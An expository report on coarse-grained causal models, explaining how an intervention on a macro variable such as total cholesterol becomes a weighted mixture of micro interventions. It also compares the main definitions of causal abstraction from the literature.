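# Coarse-grained causal models: how one macro intervention becomes a distribution over micro interventions

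## Causal models at two levels of detail

A causal model describes mathematically how the variables in a system depend on one another, in order to predict what happens when someone changes one of them. The American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright began the field in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* names two later books as particularly influential, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (2000) and by Pearl (2009). Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers use such models.

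The same system can often be modelled at different levels of detail. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a gas. A litre holds roughly 10²² particles, too many to measure individually, and someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure doesn't need to model each particle's motion. A model with the fine-grained variables is called a micro model, and one with the coarse variables is called a macro model. Setting a coarse variable to a value usually doesn't determine the fine-grained state, and the possible states may have different effects. The answer to a coarse "what if" question is then a probability distribution that combines many fine-grained answers.

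### The cholesterol model

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates the difficulty with a small hypothetical model of heart disease that much of the later literature has reused. Blood carries cholesterol in two forms, high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). In the model, HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it. Each is either high or low. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%. The fourth column below gives the probability of heart disease for each combination.

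| HDL | LDL | Share of people | Probability of heart disease | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| high | low | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| low | high | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.256 |
| high | high | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to 0.484, which is the rate of heart disease in the population when nobody intervenes. (The numbers are made up for ease of calculation and have nothing to do with real rates.)

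A structural causal model writes the same information as equations. In the definition that Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use, it has four parts: a set of unobserved causes U, a set of variables of interest V, one function for each variable in V that computes its value from other variables and from U, and a probability distribution over U. The literature also calls the unobserved causes exogenous or noise variables, and the variables of interest endogenous. For the cholesterol model, take three independent unobserved causes U₁, U₂ and U₃, each a random number between 0 and 1. Then:

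- HDL is high if U₁ < 0.2, and low otherwise.
- LDL is high if U₂ < 0.4, and low otherwise.
- Heart disease is present if U₃ < r(HDL, LDL), where r is the matching probability from the fourth column of the table.

Only the U's are random. Given their values, the equations determine the two cholesterol levels and then the disease. U₃ can be thought of as a person's resistance to heart disease from every source other than cholesterol, with a low number meaning little resistance. Spirtes and Scheines give only the probabilities, and these equations are one of several sets that reproduce them. The choice among those sets matters for counterfactuals but not for most other purposes.

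### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value. It replaces the variable's equation in the model with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fixing HDL at high is usually written do(HDL = high). Under this intervention, 60% of people have low LDL and a 0.1 chance of heart disease, and 40% have high LDL and a 0.3 chance, so the heart disease rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. Fixing HDL at low gives a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

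Conditioning, unlike intervening, leaves the system alone and selects only the people who already have a certain value. Spirtes and Scheines include a further illness, "Disease 1", which HDL causes: 90% of people with high HDL have it, and 20% of people with low HDL. Disease 1 has no effect on the heart, but people who have it are more likely to have high HDL, so their rate of heart disease is about 0.359, compared with 0.484 in the population. Giving everyone Disease 1 would leave the rate at 0.484. The two operations also differ when one reasons from effect to cause. Only about 7% of people with heart disease have high HDL, but giving everyone heart disease would leave the share of people with high HDL at 20%. For HDL itself, the two operations agree because nothing in the model influences both HDL and heart disease. The rate of heart disease among people with high HDL is 0.18 whether they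 already had it or an experimenter raised it.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another mechanism instead of a constant. If an experimenter tosses a fair coin for each person and sets HDL high on heads and low on tails, the rate of heart disease becomes 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.37, the average of the rates under the two hard interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) both treat a hard intervention as the special case of a soft one in which the new mechanism always returns the same value. In the 2026 paper, the new mechanism may also add its own randomness, as the coin does. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) instead calls an intervention hard whenever it removes all the old influences on a variable, even if a random draw replaces them, and soft only if the original causes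 still affect the variable. The coin toss would be hard under that definition, but this report counts it as soft.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The standard method for answering them has three steps, which textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) call abduction, action and prediction. One infers the unobserved causes from the evidence, intervenes, and then recomputes the outcome using those causes.

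A patient has low HDL, high LDL and heart disease, and we want to know whether they would have had heart disease if their LDL had been low. In the abduction step, we use the fact that the patient fell ill at a risk level of 0.8 to infer that U₃ was below 0.8, with every value in that range equally likely. In the action step, we set LDL to low. In the prediction step, the risk threshold for low HDL and low LDL is 0.4, so the patient would still have the disease if U₃ was below 0.4. Given that U₃ was below 0.8, the probability of this is one half. This is higher than the interventional probability of 0.4 for people with low HDL in general, because the patient's illness is evidence of low resistance.

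*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that skipping the action step of this procedure amounts to conditioning on the evidence, and skipping the abduction step amounts to answering an ordinary interventional question.

The counterfactual answer of one half depends on how the unobserved causes enter the equations. Suppose each of the four cholesterol combinations had its own independent random number instead of sharing U₃. (Xia and Bareinboim set up a model of insurance plans this way.) The patient's illness under high LDL would then carry no information about what would have happened under low LDL, and the answer would be 0.4. Both sets of equations imply the same population frequencies and the same result for every experiment on the population, so an analyst could not use such experiments to determine which set is right. The analyst could give a range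 of answers instead, but *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), which reviews methods for individual counterfactuals, notes that the intervals from one popular method, conformal inference, are often wide.

### Total cholesterol as an abstraction map

Doctors commonly report a patient's total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines add it to their model as a variable with three values: low when HDL and LDL are both low, medium when exactly one of them is high, and high when both are. This rule is an abstraction map, a function that assigns to each state of the micro model the state of the macro model it counts as. Authors usually write it τ (tau):

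- τ(HDL low, LDL low) = low
- τ(HDL low, LDL high) = medium
- τ(HDL high, LDL low) = medium
- τ(HDL high, LDL high) = high

The map leaves heart disease unchanged, since both models contain it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) codes low as 0 and high as 1, so the map becomes addition, with results 0, 1 and 2. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a much larger map of the same kind as its running example. Its micro variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific, and its macro variables are a few climate states, including El Niño.

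Like most such maps, this one is many-to-one, taking four micro states to three macro states. The probability of each macro state is the sum of the probabilities of the micro states that map to it, so total cholesterol is low in 48% of people, medium in 12% + 32% = 44%, and high in 8%. A patient's HDL and LDL levels determine the total, but they can't be recovered from a medium total alone.

HDL and LDL cause heart disease, but they make up total cholesterol by definition rather than causing it. Spirtes and Scheines mark the difference by drawing the arrows from HDL and LDL to the total in bold. A hard intervention on heart disease breaks its dependence on cholesterol, so in the altered model the disease can be present alongside any combination of HDL and LDL. No experiment can break the total's dependence on HDL and LDL. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out in *Causal Models with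 Constraints* that one cannot set LDL to 120 mg/dL, HDL to 70 and their total to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. Yet a standard causal model that listed all three as separate variables would allow it. The same problem would arise if a model listed a person's weight in pounds and in kilograms as separate variables.

Their remedy is to add the definition to the model as a constraint, together with an operation that disconnects chosen variables from their causal equations. If one sets the total and disconnects only LDL, the other components stay the same and LDL absorbs the whole change. If one disconnects all the components, many solutions fit and the model does not select among them. The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which components should change. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality*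 (2022) notes that averages have the same problem. There are infinitely many ways to raise the average of two quantities, such as raising the first, raising the second, or raising one a great deal while lowering the other.

### The mixture formula

Since the total has no mechanism of its own to replace, an intervention on it has to be an intervention on HDL and LDL. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) makes this the definition: to set a macro variable to a value is to set the micro variables to some state that the map sends to that value. Any micro intervention that does this is a realisation of the macro one. Write X for the micro variables (here HDL and LDL together), M for the macro variable (total cholesterol) and Y for the outcome (heart disease). The effect of the macro intervention is then

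P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σₓ w(x | m) · P(Y | do(X = x)),

where the sum runs over every micro state x with τ(x) = m. In words: take each realisation of the macro intervention, find the outcome distribution it produces in the micro model, multiply by the probability that this realisation is the one carried out, and add up the results. The numbers w(x | m) are the realisation weights. For each m they are non-negative and sum to 1. The resulting distribution is a mixture of the outcome distributions of the realisations, and the arithmetic is that of the coin toss above, with weights in place of the coin. For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum.

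Two of the three settings of total cholesterol need no thought about weights. Only one micro state counts as low, so its weight is 1 and the probability of heart disease under do(total = low) is 0.4, straight from the table. In the same way do(total = high) gives 0.3. For medium there are two realisations, and the formula reads

P(Y | do(total = medium)) = w(HDL low, LDL high | medium) · P(Y | do(HDL low, LDL high)) + w(HDL high, LDL low | medium) · P(Y | do(HDL high, LDL low)).

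The effect of a macro intervention here depends on the weights given to the micro interventions that realise it, unless they all lead to the same outcome distribution.

The formula also assumes that the choice of realisation does not depend on the unobserved causes of the outcome. If doctors steered patients with low resistance towards one diet and patients with high resistance towards another, the outcomes in each group would no longer match P(Y | do(X = x)), and averaging those terms would give the wrong answer. To allow for such cases, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes an intervention on an aggregate by a joint distribution over the components, the outcome and the other variables in the system, including the unobserved ones. It calls this the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution, or ACID. The realisation weights are the part of the ACID that concerns the components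 alone.

Xia and Bareinboim describe a hard intervention at the high level as a soft intervention at the low level, because fixing total cholesterol replaces the mechanisms of HDL and LDL with a random draw from the states that produce that total. HDL and LDL have to be drawn jointly. If the total is medium and both combinations that produce it have nonzero probability, HDL is high exactly when LDL is low, so the two levels, which were independent in the population, become perfectly dependent. The manipulations that Spirtes and Scheines define force independent distributions on the variables, so this draw is not a single manipulation in their sense.

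The weights have to come from outside the micro model. The micro model contains probabilities for HDL and LDL, but these describe untreated people, and an intervention on cholesterol replaces the mechanisms that produced them. Whether it is sensible to reuse them as weights depends on the intervention. The micro model gives the effect of setting each micro state, but not which states a given diet or drug will produce. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) makes the general point that a causal model does not by itself settle which real-world actions count as which interventions. Its example is a variable recording whether a patient had cataract surgery, which takes the same value even though different doctors may operate in different places with slightly different equipment.

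*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) therefore requires the modeller to state how each macro intervention happens at the micro level. The modeller does this with an intervention kernel, a table of realisation weights with one distribution for each macro intervention. A modeller who knows that patients only received a few particular diets can write that into the kernel. In the cholesterol model, low and high have one realisation each and medium has two, whose weights sum to one, so the weight on one of the medium states determines the whole kernel.

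## Finding the micro interventions behind a macro one and testing whether they agree

The realisations of a macro intervention are all the micro states that the abstraction map τ sends to the chosen macro value m. This set is the preimage of m, written τ⁻¹(m). For medium total cholesterol, the preimage contains the two states in which exactly one component is high.

Preimages can be far larger than this. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a macro model that records only how many people in each group vote for the proposal. Setting one group's total to 20 can be done in about 573 million ways, one for each choice of 20 people out of 33, which is too many to go through one by one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) works out the preimage of each value that the macro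 intervention sets, then draws a micro state from it.

### Removing what nobody can carry out

Some states in the preimage may be impossible to bring about in practice, so the next step is to remove them. Rubenstein and colleagues do this by attaching a set of allowed interventions to each causal model. In their example, a person in a room with a window and two light bulbs can remove the bulbs but has no curtains and no access to the light switch. The model therefore has four allowed interventions: do nothing, remove one bulb, remove the other, or remove both. The equations would still make sense with a bulb fixed at "on", but the person in the room cannot do this. Beckers and Halpern interpret the set more loosely, as the interventions that someone cares about, for instance because they control the variables involved.

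Excluding micro states that can't be produced can resolve the ambiguity in the cholesterol example. Suppose a clinic can produce low HDL with high LDL but not high HDL with low LDL. For that clinic, setting total cholesterol to medium has only one realisation, and the rate of heart disease under it is 0.8.

*Lost in Aggregation* points out that an intervention on an aggregate may or may not cut the components off from their own causes. A doctor could fix both cholesterol levels, so that the patient's genes and habits no longer influence them. Or the doctor could adjust the treatment until the total is medium, and let genes and habits determine which component is high. The list of realisations is the same either way, but the mixture formula may fail in the second case, because genes and habits can also affect the heart by other routes.

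### Micro interventions that match no macro intervention

A micro intervention may not correspond to any macro intervention. In the election, suppose someone persuades a single voter to vote yes. The total for that voter's group can then be anything from 1 to 33. No setting of the group total describes this, because setting the total would fix it at one number, and leaving it alone would also allow 0.

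Beckers and Halpern turn this reasoning into a definition. Take a micro intervention that sets some variables to values x, and write Rst(x) for the set of all micro states in which those variables have those values. Apply the abstraction map to every state in the set. If the result is exactly the set of macro states in which some macro variables have values y, then setting those macro variables to y is the matching macro intervention. In symbols, the micro intervention x matches the macro intervention y when

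τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

At most one such y exists, so the rule gives a function ω_τ from micro interventions to macro interventions. The function is undefined for micro interventions without a match.

In the cholesterol model, setting HDL to low and LDL to high leaves only heart disease free to vary. The compatible macro states are "medium, diseased" and "medium, healthy". These are the states that do(total = medium) permits, so the two interventions match. Setting HDL to high and leaving LDL alone permits medium and high totals but no low ones. No macro intervention permits exactly those totals, so ω_τ is undefined for this intervention, even though the micro model gives a heart disease rate of 0.18 for it.

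### Setting total cholesterol to medium

The two realisations of a medium total give heart disease rates of 0.8 (when LDL is high) and 0.1 (when HDL is high), compared with 0.484 when nobody intervenes. Setting the total to medium could therefore raise the rate or lower it. Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the question of what the intervention does:

- Give the whole range of effects, which here means reporting that the rate is either 0.1 or 0.8.
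- Put a prior probability on the underlying variables and average. With equal weights on the two realisations, the answer would be 0.45.
- Output "can't tell".
- Give one of the possible values, such as 0.1, without any sign that others exist.

Spirtes and Scheines regard the range as the most informative answer without further information. It also covers mixed policies. If a fraction w of patients get low HDL with high LDL and the rest get the opposite, the rate is 0.1 + 0.7w, which lies between 0.1 and 0.8. Answering "can't tell" is safe but discards those bounds. A single number is misleading, and they note that a randomised clinical trial on total cholesterol would produce one. A trial of a drug that works by raising HDL would give a rate of 0.1, and researchers could not tell from its data that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have led to 0.8. They may not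 know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, something like this happened historically, when some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others found that it increased it.

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that the probability of heart disease is 0.1 with a low total, 0.3 with a medium total and 0.8 with a high total, regardless of which component is high. The table also includes Disease 1, which HDL causes, and Disease 2, which LDL causes.

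| Probability of | Low HDL, high LDL | High HDL, low LDL |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, original numbers | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Heart disease, second example | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Disease 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Disease 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the second example, setting the total to medium has what they call a determinate effect on heart disease. Its effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, because the probability of Disease 1 is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on how the total is set. Realisations of the same macro intervention can therefore have the same effect on one outcome but different effects on another, so a macro model that is sound for heart disease may stop being sound once it includes Disease 1.

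### Exact transformation

With two realisations and a few outcomes, a glance at the table is enough. Larger models need a definition of agreement that covers every allowed intervention at once. The most permissive of the standard definitions is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues. It uses a function ω that assigns a macro intervention to each allowed micro intervention i, and it requires that

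τ(P_micro(· | do(i))) = P_macro(· | do(ω(i))) for every allowed i.

There are two ways to compute the macro-level effect of a micro intervention. One is to carry out the intervention in the micro model, obtain a distribution over micro states, and add up the probabilities of the states that the map sends to the same macro state. The other is to translate the intervention into a macro intervention first and carry that out in the macro model. Both must give the same distribution over macro states. If they do for every allowed intervention, the macro model is enough to predict the macro-level effects of those interventions.

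The original cholesterol model fails if both realisations of a medium total are allowed. Each makes the total medium with certainty, so ω has to map both to do(total = medium). The macro model has only one heart disease rate for that intervention, and it can't be both 0.8 and 0.1. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general may come from applying a transformation that is not exact.

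The function ω must also map at least one micro intervention to every macro intervention, and it must preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the second keeps everything the first sets and also sets more variables. For example, removing one bulb comes before removing both.

Without the condition on order, the distributions can match even when the interventions make no sense. Rubenstein and colleagues construct a system in which X₂ is set to the negative of X₁. The macro variable is their sum, which is zero when nobody intervenes. Setting X₂ to zero makes the sum vary randomly. A badly chosen macro model can match every distribution and still treat the untouched system as an intervention that fixes the sum at zero, and the system with X₂ fixed as untouched.

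In another of their examples, X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 then makes the sum 1, and setting both variables to 0 makes it 0. At the micro level, someone can set X₂ to 0 and then also set X₁ to 0. In the macro model, this would have to count as fixing the sum at 1 and then, without undoing that, fixing it at 0.

### What equality of effects requires

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can pass the test, under a condition that shows how much agreement is needed. The micro model has causes X₁, …, Xₙ and effects Y₁, …, Yₘ, related by

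Yᵢ = aᵢ₁X₁ + … + aᵢₙXₙ + Vᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the strength of the influence of Xⱼ on Yᵢ, and Vᵢ is noise. The macro model keeps only the average cause X̄ and the average effect Ȳ. The allowed interventions set all the X's together, all the Y's together, or both groups.

To find the effect on the average, add up the equations for all the Y's and divide by m. Each Xⱼ then appears with the coefficient (a₁ⱼ + … + aₘⱼ)/m, which is its total influence on all the Y's, divided by m. If every Xⱼ has the same total influence a, the coefficient is a/m for all of them, and the X's enter only through their sum, which is nX̄. The result is

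Ȳ = (an/m)·X̄ + V̄,

where V̄ is the average noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, which leaves out a factor of n. Beckers and Halpern give it correctly.)

In a model with two causes and two effects, suppose X₁ influences Y₁ with strength 1 and Y₂ with strength 2, while X₂ influences Y₁ with strength 2 and Y₂ with strength 1. Each cause then has a total influence of 3. Someone who wants an average cause of 2 could set (X₁, X₂) to (4, 0), (0, 4) or (2, 2). Ignoring noise, the resulting values of (Y₁, Y₂) are (4, 8), (8, 4) and (6, 6). The individual effects differ, but their average is 6 each time, as the formula predicts.

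If X₂ is weakened so that it influences Y₁ with strength 1 and Y₂ not at all, setting X₁ to 4 and X₂ to 0 still gives an average effect of 6, but setting X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 4 gives an average of 2. Both settings have the same X̄, so no equation that uses only X̄ can reproduce both results. The components therefore need identical effects only on the quantities the macro model includes. The result also depends on the restricted set of interventions, because setting X₁ alone leaves X̄ free to vary with X₂, and no intervention on the averages corresponds to that.

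### Uniform transformation

Because an exact transformation compares probability distributions, a convenient choice of distribution can hide a mismatch between two models. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated causal models. In each model, the unobserved causes take one fixed setting with probability 1 and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, so the model is always in a single state. If the abstraction map sends every state of one model to the single state of the other, the distributions match trivially, and each model is an exact transformation of the other. The comparison covers only the state with probability 1, so differences between the models' equations don't affect the result.

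Their remedy is to require the match for every distribution of the micro model's unobserved causes. A macro model is a uniform transformation if, whatever distribution one puts on the unobserved causes of the micro model, some distribution on those of the macro model makes the transformation exact. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition with no probabilities in it. There has to be a function τ_U, from settings of the micro model's unobserved causes to settings of the macro model's, such that

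τ(M_micro(u, i)) = M_macro(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

Here M(u, i) is a model's state under intervention i when its unobserved causes are u. If u describes a person, the two levels have to agree about each person, while an exact transformation only needs them to agree about the population.

The second cholesterol example can pass the weaker test and fail this one. Suppose that when LDL is the high component, people fall ill if their resistance to heart disease (U₃, a random number between 0 and 1) is below 0.3, and when HDL is the high component, they fall ill if U₃ is above 0.7. The illness rate is 0.3 under both realisations, so a macro model with that rate is an exact transformation. But in a population where everyone has U₃ = 0.2, high LDL would make everyone ill and high HDL would make no one ill, so no macro model can be a uniform transformation. If people with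 U₃ below 0.3 fall ill in both cases instead, the example passes both tests.

### Tau-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

A uniform transformation still lets the modeller choose ω, and Beckers and Halpern show how that choice can be misused. They compare two models that each have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. X₂ copies X₁ in the copying model, while neither variable influences the other in the independent model. The only allowed interventions set X₁ in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the independent one. If ω matches "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the copying model.

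In another of their examples, the macro model has an extra variable that no micro state switches off. The equations for the "off" case can be anything without affecting the test, and the supposedly coarser macro model is more detailed than the micro model.

A τ-abstraction excludes both cases. It uses the same equation as a uniform transformation, with ω_τ in place of a freely chosen ω:

τ(M_micro(u, i)) = M_macro(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

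The map τ now determines which interventions match. In the copying model, τ leaves the values of X₁ and X₂ unchanged, so "set X₁ to 0" could only match "set X₁ to 0". Every macro state must also come from some micro state, and every setting of the macro model's unobserved causes must come from some micro setting, which rules out the variable that never switches off. The allowed macro interventions must be exactly those that match an allowed micro intervention.

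A τ-abstraction may still have few allowed interventions. A strong τ-abstraction has to work with all the micro interventions for which ω_τ is defined, and these have to cover every possible macro intervention:

{ω_τ(i) : ω_τ(i) is defined} = all macro interventions.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate what this excludes with a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The macro variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500. If the upper count is set to zero, for example, the left count can't exceed 2,500. So no micro intervention amounts to setting one count and leaving the other unrestricted. The macro model is a τ-abstraction, because one can set both counts together, but it isn't a strong τ-abstraction.

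The strictest definition in their sequence is constructive abstraction. It adds to strong abstraction the requirement that one can divide the micro variables into separate groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each macro variable, and compute each macro variable from its own group:

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)).

Micro variables that the macro model ignores go into a leftover group. Groups can't overlap, so macro variables can't share components, as the two pixel counts do. Total cholesterol has the right form, with HDL and LDL in one group and heart disease in another. The second cholesterol example is a constructive abstraction when the same people fall ill under both realisations. The averaging model is also a constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice.

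All of these definitions compare how whole models behave under intervention. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) recover exact transformations and constructive abstraction as special cases of one general definition. They also propose a stricter test that applies to each mechanism separately. If c is a mechanism of the macro model and π(c) is the arrangement of micro mechanisms that does the same job, then translating the inputs and then applying c must give the same result as applying π(c) and then translating the output. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples would pass this test, and report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

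### The invariance condition

The tests above all need a macro model to compare with. The invariance condition needs only the micro model and the map, so a modeller can check it before building anything. Xia and Bareinboim state it for maps that divide the micro variables into groups, as a constructive abstraction does. Write f_C(v, u) for the values that the equations of the variables in group C produce when their inputs come from the micro state v and the unobserved causes are u. The condition is that

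if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u)) for every group C and every u.

If two micro states look the same at the macro level, the equations must give outputs for them that also look the same at that level, whatever the unobserved causes are.

With the original cholesterol numbers, a person has heart disease if U₃ is below 0.8 when LDL is the high component, or below 0.1 when HDL is. Anyone with a U₃ from 0.1 up to 0.8 would be ill in the first case and healthy in the second, so the condition fails for 70% of people.

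Xia and Bareinboim use an example with three insurance plans, in which a data scientist groups the two cheap plans together. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other, which violates the condition. Their model would violate it even if both probabilities were 0.9, because the outcome under each plan depends on its own random number. For 18% of customers, a claim would then succeed under one plan and fail under the other.

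The invariance condition requires more than is needed to predict how many claims will succeed. If both cheap plans had a success rate of 0.9, "give everyone a cheap plan" would have a definite effect on the overall rate. The condition is the right test for someone who also wants to use the macro model to answer questions about individual customers.

### Agreement makes the weights irrelevant

When all the realisations of a macro intervention lead to the same outcome probability q, the mixture formula simplifies. Each term is a weight multiplied by q, and the weights sum to 1, so

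P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σₓ w(x | m) · q = q.

In the second cholesterol example, the heart disease rate under a medium total is 0.3 for any choice of weights, and a clinical trial would measure that rate with any drug that produces a medium total.

An exact transformation guarantees this only if the choice of realisation doesn't depend on the unobserved causes of the outcome. In the version of the example where high LDL harms people with U₃ below 0.3 and high HDL harms people with U₃ above 0.7, a doctor who happened to give each group the treatment that harms it would produce a heart disease rate of 0.6, while one who gave each group the other treatment would produce a rate of zero. This can't happen under the invariance condition, because each person's outcome is the same whichever realisation they get.

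### How often realisations agree

There are good reasons to expect disagreement. Spirtes and Scheines observe that the arrows of their causal graph never imply that the realisations agree about heart disease. Agreement requires two separate probabilities in the micro model to be exactly equal, and faithfulness, a common assumption in causal discovery, rules out such coincidences. Xia and Bareinboim add that simplifying data always loses information, and that the invariance condition fails if any of the lost information matters to something downstream. People who use such simplifications usually assume the condition holds and can rarely check, because they don't know the true micro model.

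*Phenomenological Causality* goes further and claims that, for the macro variables people discuss in real life, the effect of an intervention depends so heavily on how it is carried out that even a weak consistency condition that holds is hard to find. In one of its examples, a strict speed limit reduces traffic on a road by pushing drivers onto other roads, while better public transport reduces it without pushing drivers elsewhere.

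The paper also gives a toy model in which even the direction of causation is unclear. X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. The macro variables are the average of the X's and the average of the Y's. Someone who changes the averages by acting on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, while someone who acts on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse.

The main response to disagreement is to restrict the allowed interventions, which often restores agreement. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a macro model that records only its kinetic energy (½ × mass × velocity²) and potential energy (9.81 × mass × height). Setting only the mass is compatible with any combination of energies, since the velocity and height could be anything, so ω_τ maps it to doing nothing. But an object with a velocity and height of 1 has energies of 0.5 and 9.81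 if its mass is set to 1, and twice that if its mass is set to 2. The macro model makes only one prediction for doing nothing, so it can't match both results. If the modeller allows only interventions that set all three quantities, the macro model becomes a τ-abstraction.

Restricting the allowed interventions can rule out doing nothing, as another of their examples shows. Three independent on-off variables determine two macro variables: Y₁ is on if X₁ or X₃ is on, and Y₂ is on if X₂ or X₃ is on. ω_τ maps switching X₃ off and doing nothing to the same macro intervention, but they give different results. If each X is on half the time, both Y's are off with probability 1/8 when nobody intervenes and 1/4 when X₃ is switched off. The results agree if every allowed intervention includes switching X₃ off, but then doing nothing isn't allowed, so the macro model isn't a valid description of the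 system when left alone.

Both sides accept that the available actions determine whether a macro model is valid. Rubenstein and colleagues, whose exact transformations depend on restricted sets of interventions, acknowledge that larger sets would break them. The two sides disagree about whether suitable sets exist for the variables people care about, and the answer varies from case to case. The person in the room with two light bulbs has only four options, but new diets and drugs keep adding ways to change total cholesterol. If a clinic could produce a medium total only through high LDL, its macro model would be consistent, with a heart disease rate of 0.8. The model of a clinic that could do it only through high HDL would also be consistent, but with a rate of 0.1. Either model would become incorrect once its clinic could also use the other clinic's drug.

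A restriction is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that nobody will set the variable another way. If several realisations remain and have different effects, the modeller can accept an approximate match or redefine the macro variable, for example by grouping only micro states with the same effect, as *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* does. A modeller who wants to keep total cholesterol as the macro variable and give a single answer for a medium total has to choose weights for the realisations.

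## Choosing the probabilities of the micro interventions

If a fraction w of patients reach a medium total through low HDL and high LDL, the rate of heart disease is 0.1 + 0.7w, as shown above. This equals the population rate of 0.484 when w is about 0.55, so the intervention raises the rate if w is higher and reduces it if w is lower. The table shows the results of the main ways of choosing w.

| Weights | Low HDL, high LDL | High HDL, low LDL | Rate of heart disease | Compared with 0.484 |
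|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.45 | lower |
| Natural | 8/11 | 3/11 | 0.609 | higher |
| From a policy (a drug that raises HDL in 90% of patients and LDL in the rest) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | lower |
| None | any | any | 0.1 to 0.8 | could be either |

Equal and natural weights give opposite advice, although both use the same micro model and the same abstraction map.

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners will find it hard to agree on weights, because real systems have many micro variables and a vast number of possible interventions. One of its examples is the effect of a rise in GDP on civil conflict. An economist would need to assign a probability to every way of spreading the rise across industries and regions.

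### What a causal claim about an aggregate presupposes

*Lost in Aggregation* argues that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes a choice of weights, even if the person making the claim never mentions one. For example, someone might claim that an extra year of education raises wages by a certain amount. Unless a year of kindergarten and a year of high school have the same effect on wages, that claim is about a particular mix of the two.

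The paper's ACID (the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution) describes such a choice in full. Suppose an aggregate A is a weighted sum of components, A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ, and the outcome Y depends on the components and on an unobserved cause U. The ACID for setting A to a is the joint distribution of all the variables under that intervention:

P(u, a₁, …, aₖ, y | do(A = a)).

If the intervention cuts the components off from their own causes, this splits into three factors:

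P(u) · P\*(a₁, …, aₖ; a) · P(y | a₁, …, aₖ, u).

The first and last factors are the same as in the untouched system. Only P\* is new, and it contains the realisation weights. For a medium total in the cholesterol model, P\* consists of w and 1 − w.

*Lost in Aggregation* places further conditions on an ACID. One is that P\* must respect the aggregation rule by giving zero probability to any combination of components that doesn't produce the value a. This has to hold for each patient, not just on average. Suppose we code low, medium and high totals as 0, 1 and 2. A clinic that gives half its patients a low total and half a high one achieves an average of 1. The rate of heart disease would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, but no patient would have a medium total. Zhu and colleagues impose the same requirement, and object that earlier proposals for weighting micro interventions allow interventions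 that match the intended macro value only on average.

Another condition is value independence, which requires that raising the aggregate by one unit have the same effect from every starting value. Without it, no single number can be called "the effect of total cholesterol". The condition is demanding, as the cholesterol model illustrates. The rate is 0.4 under a low total and 0.3 under a high one, whatever the weights. With natural weights, going from low to medium raises the rate by 0.209, and going from medium to high lowers it by 0.309. With equal weights, the changes are +0.05 and −0.15. The two changes are equal only if the rate for a medium total is 0.35, which requires w = 5/14, and there is no other reason to choose that weight.

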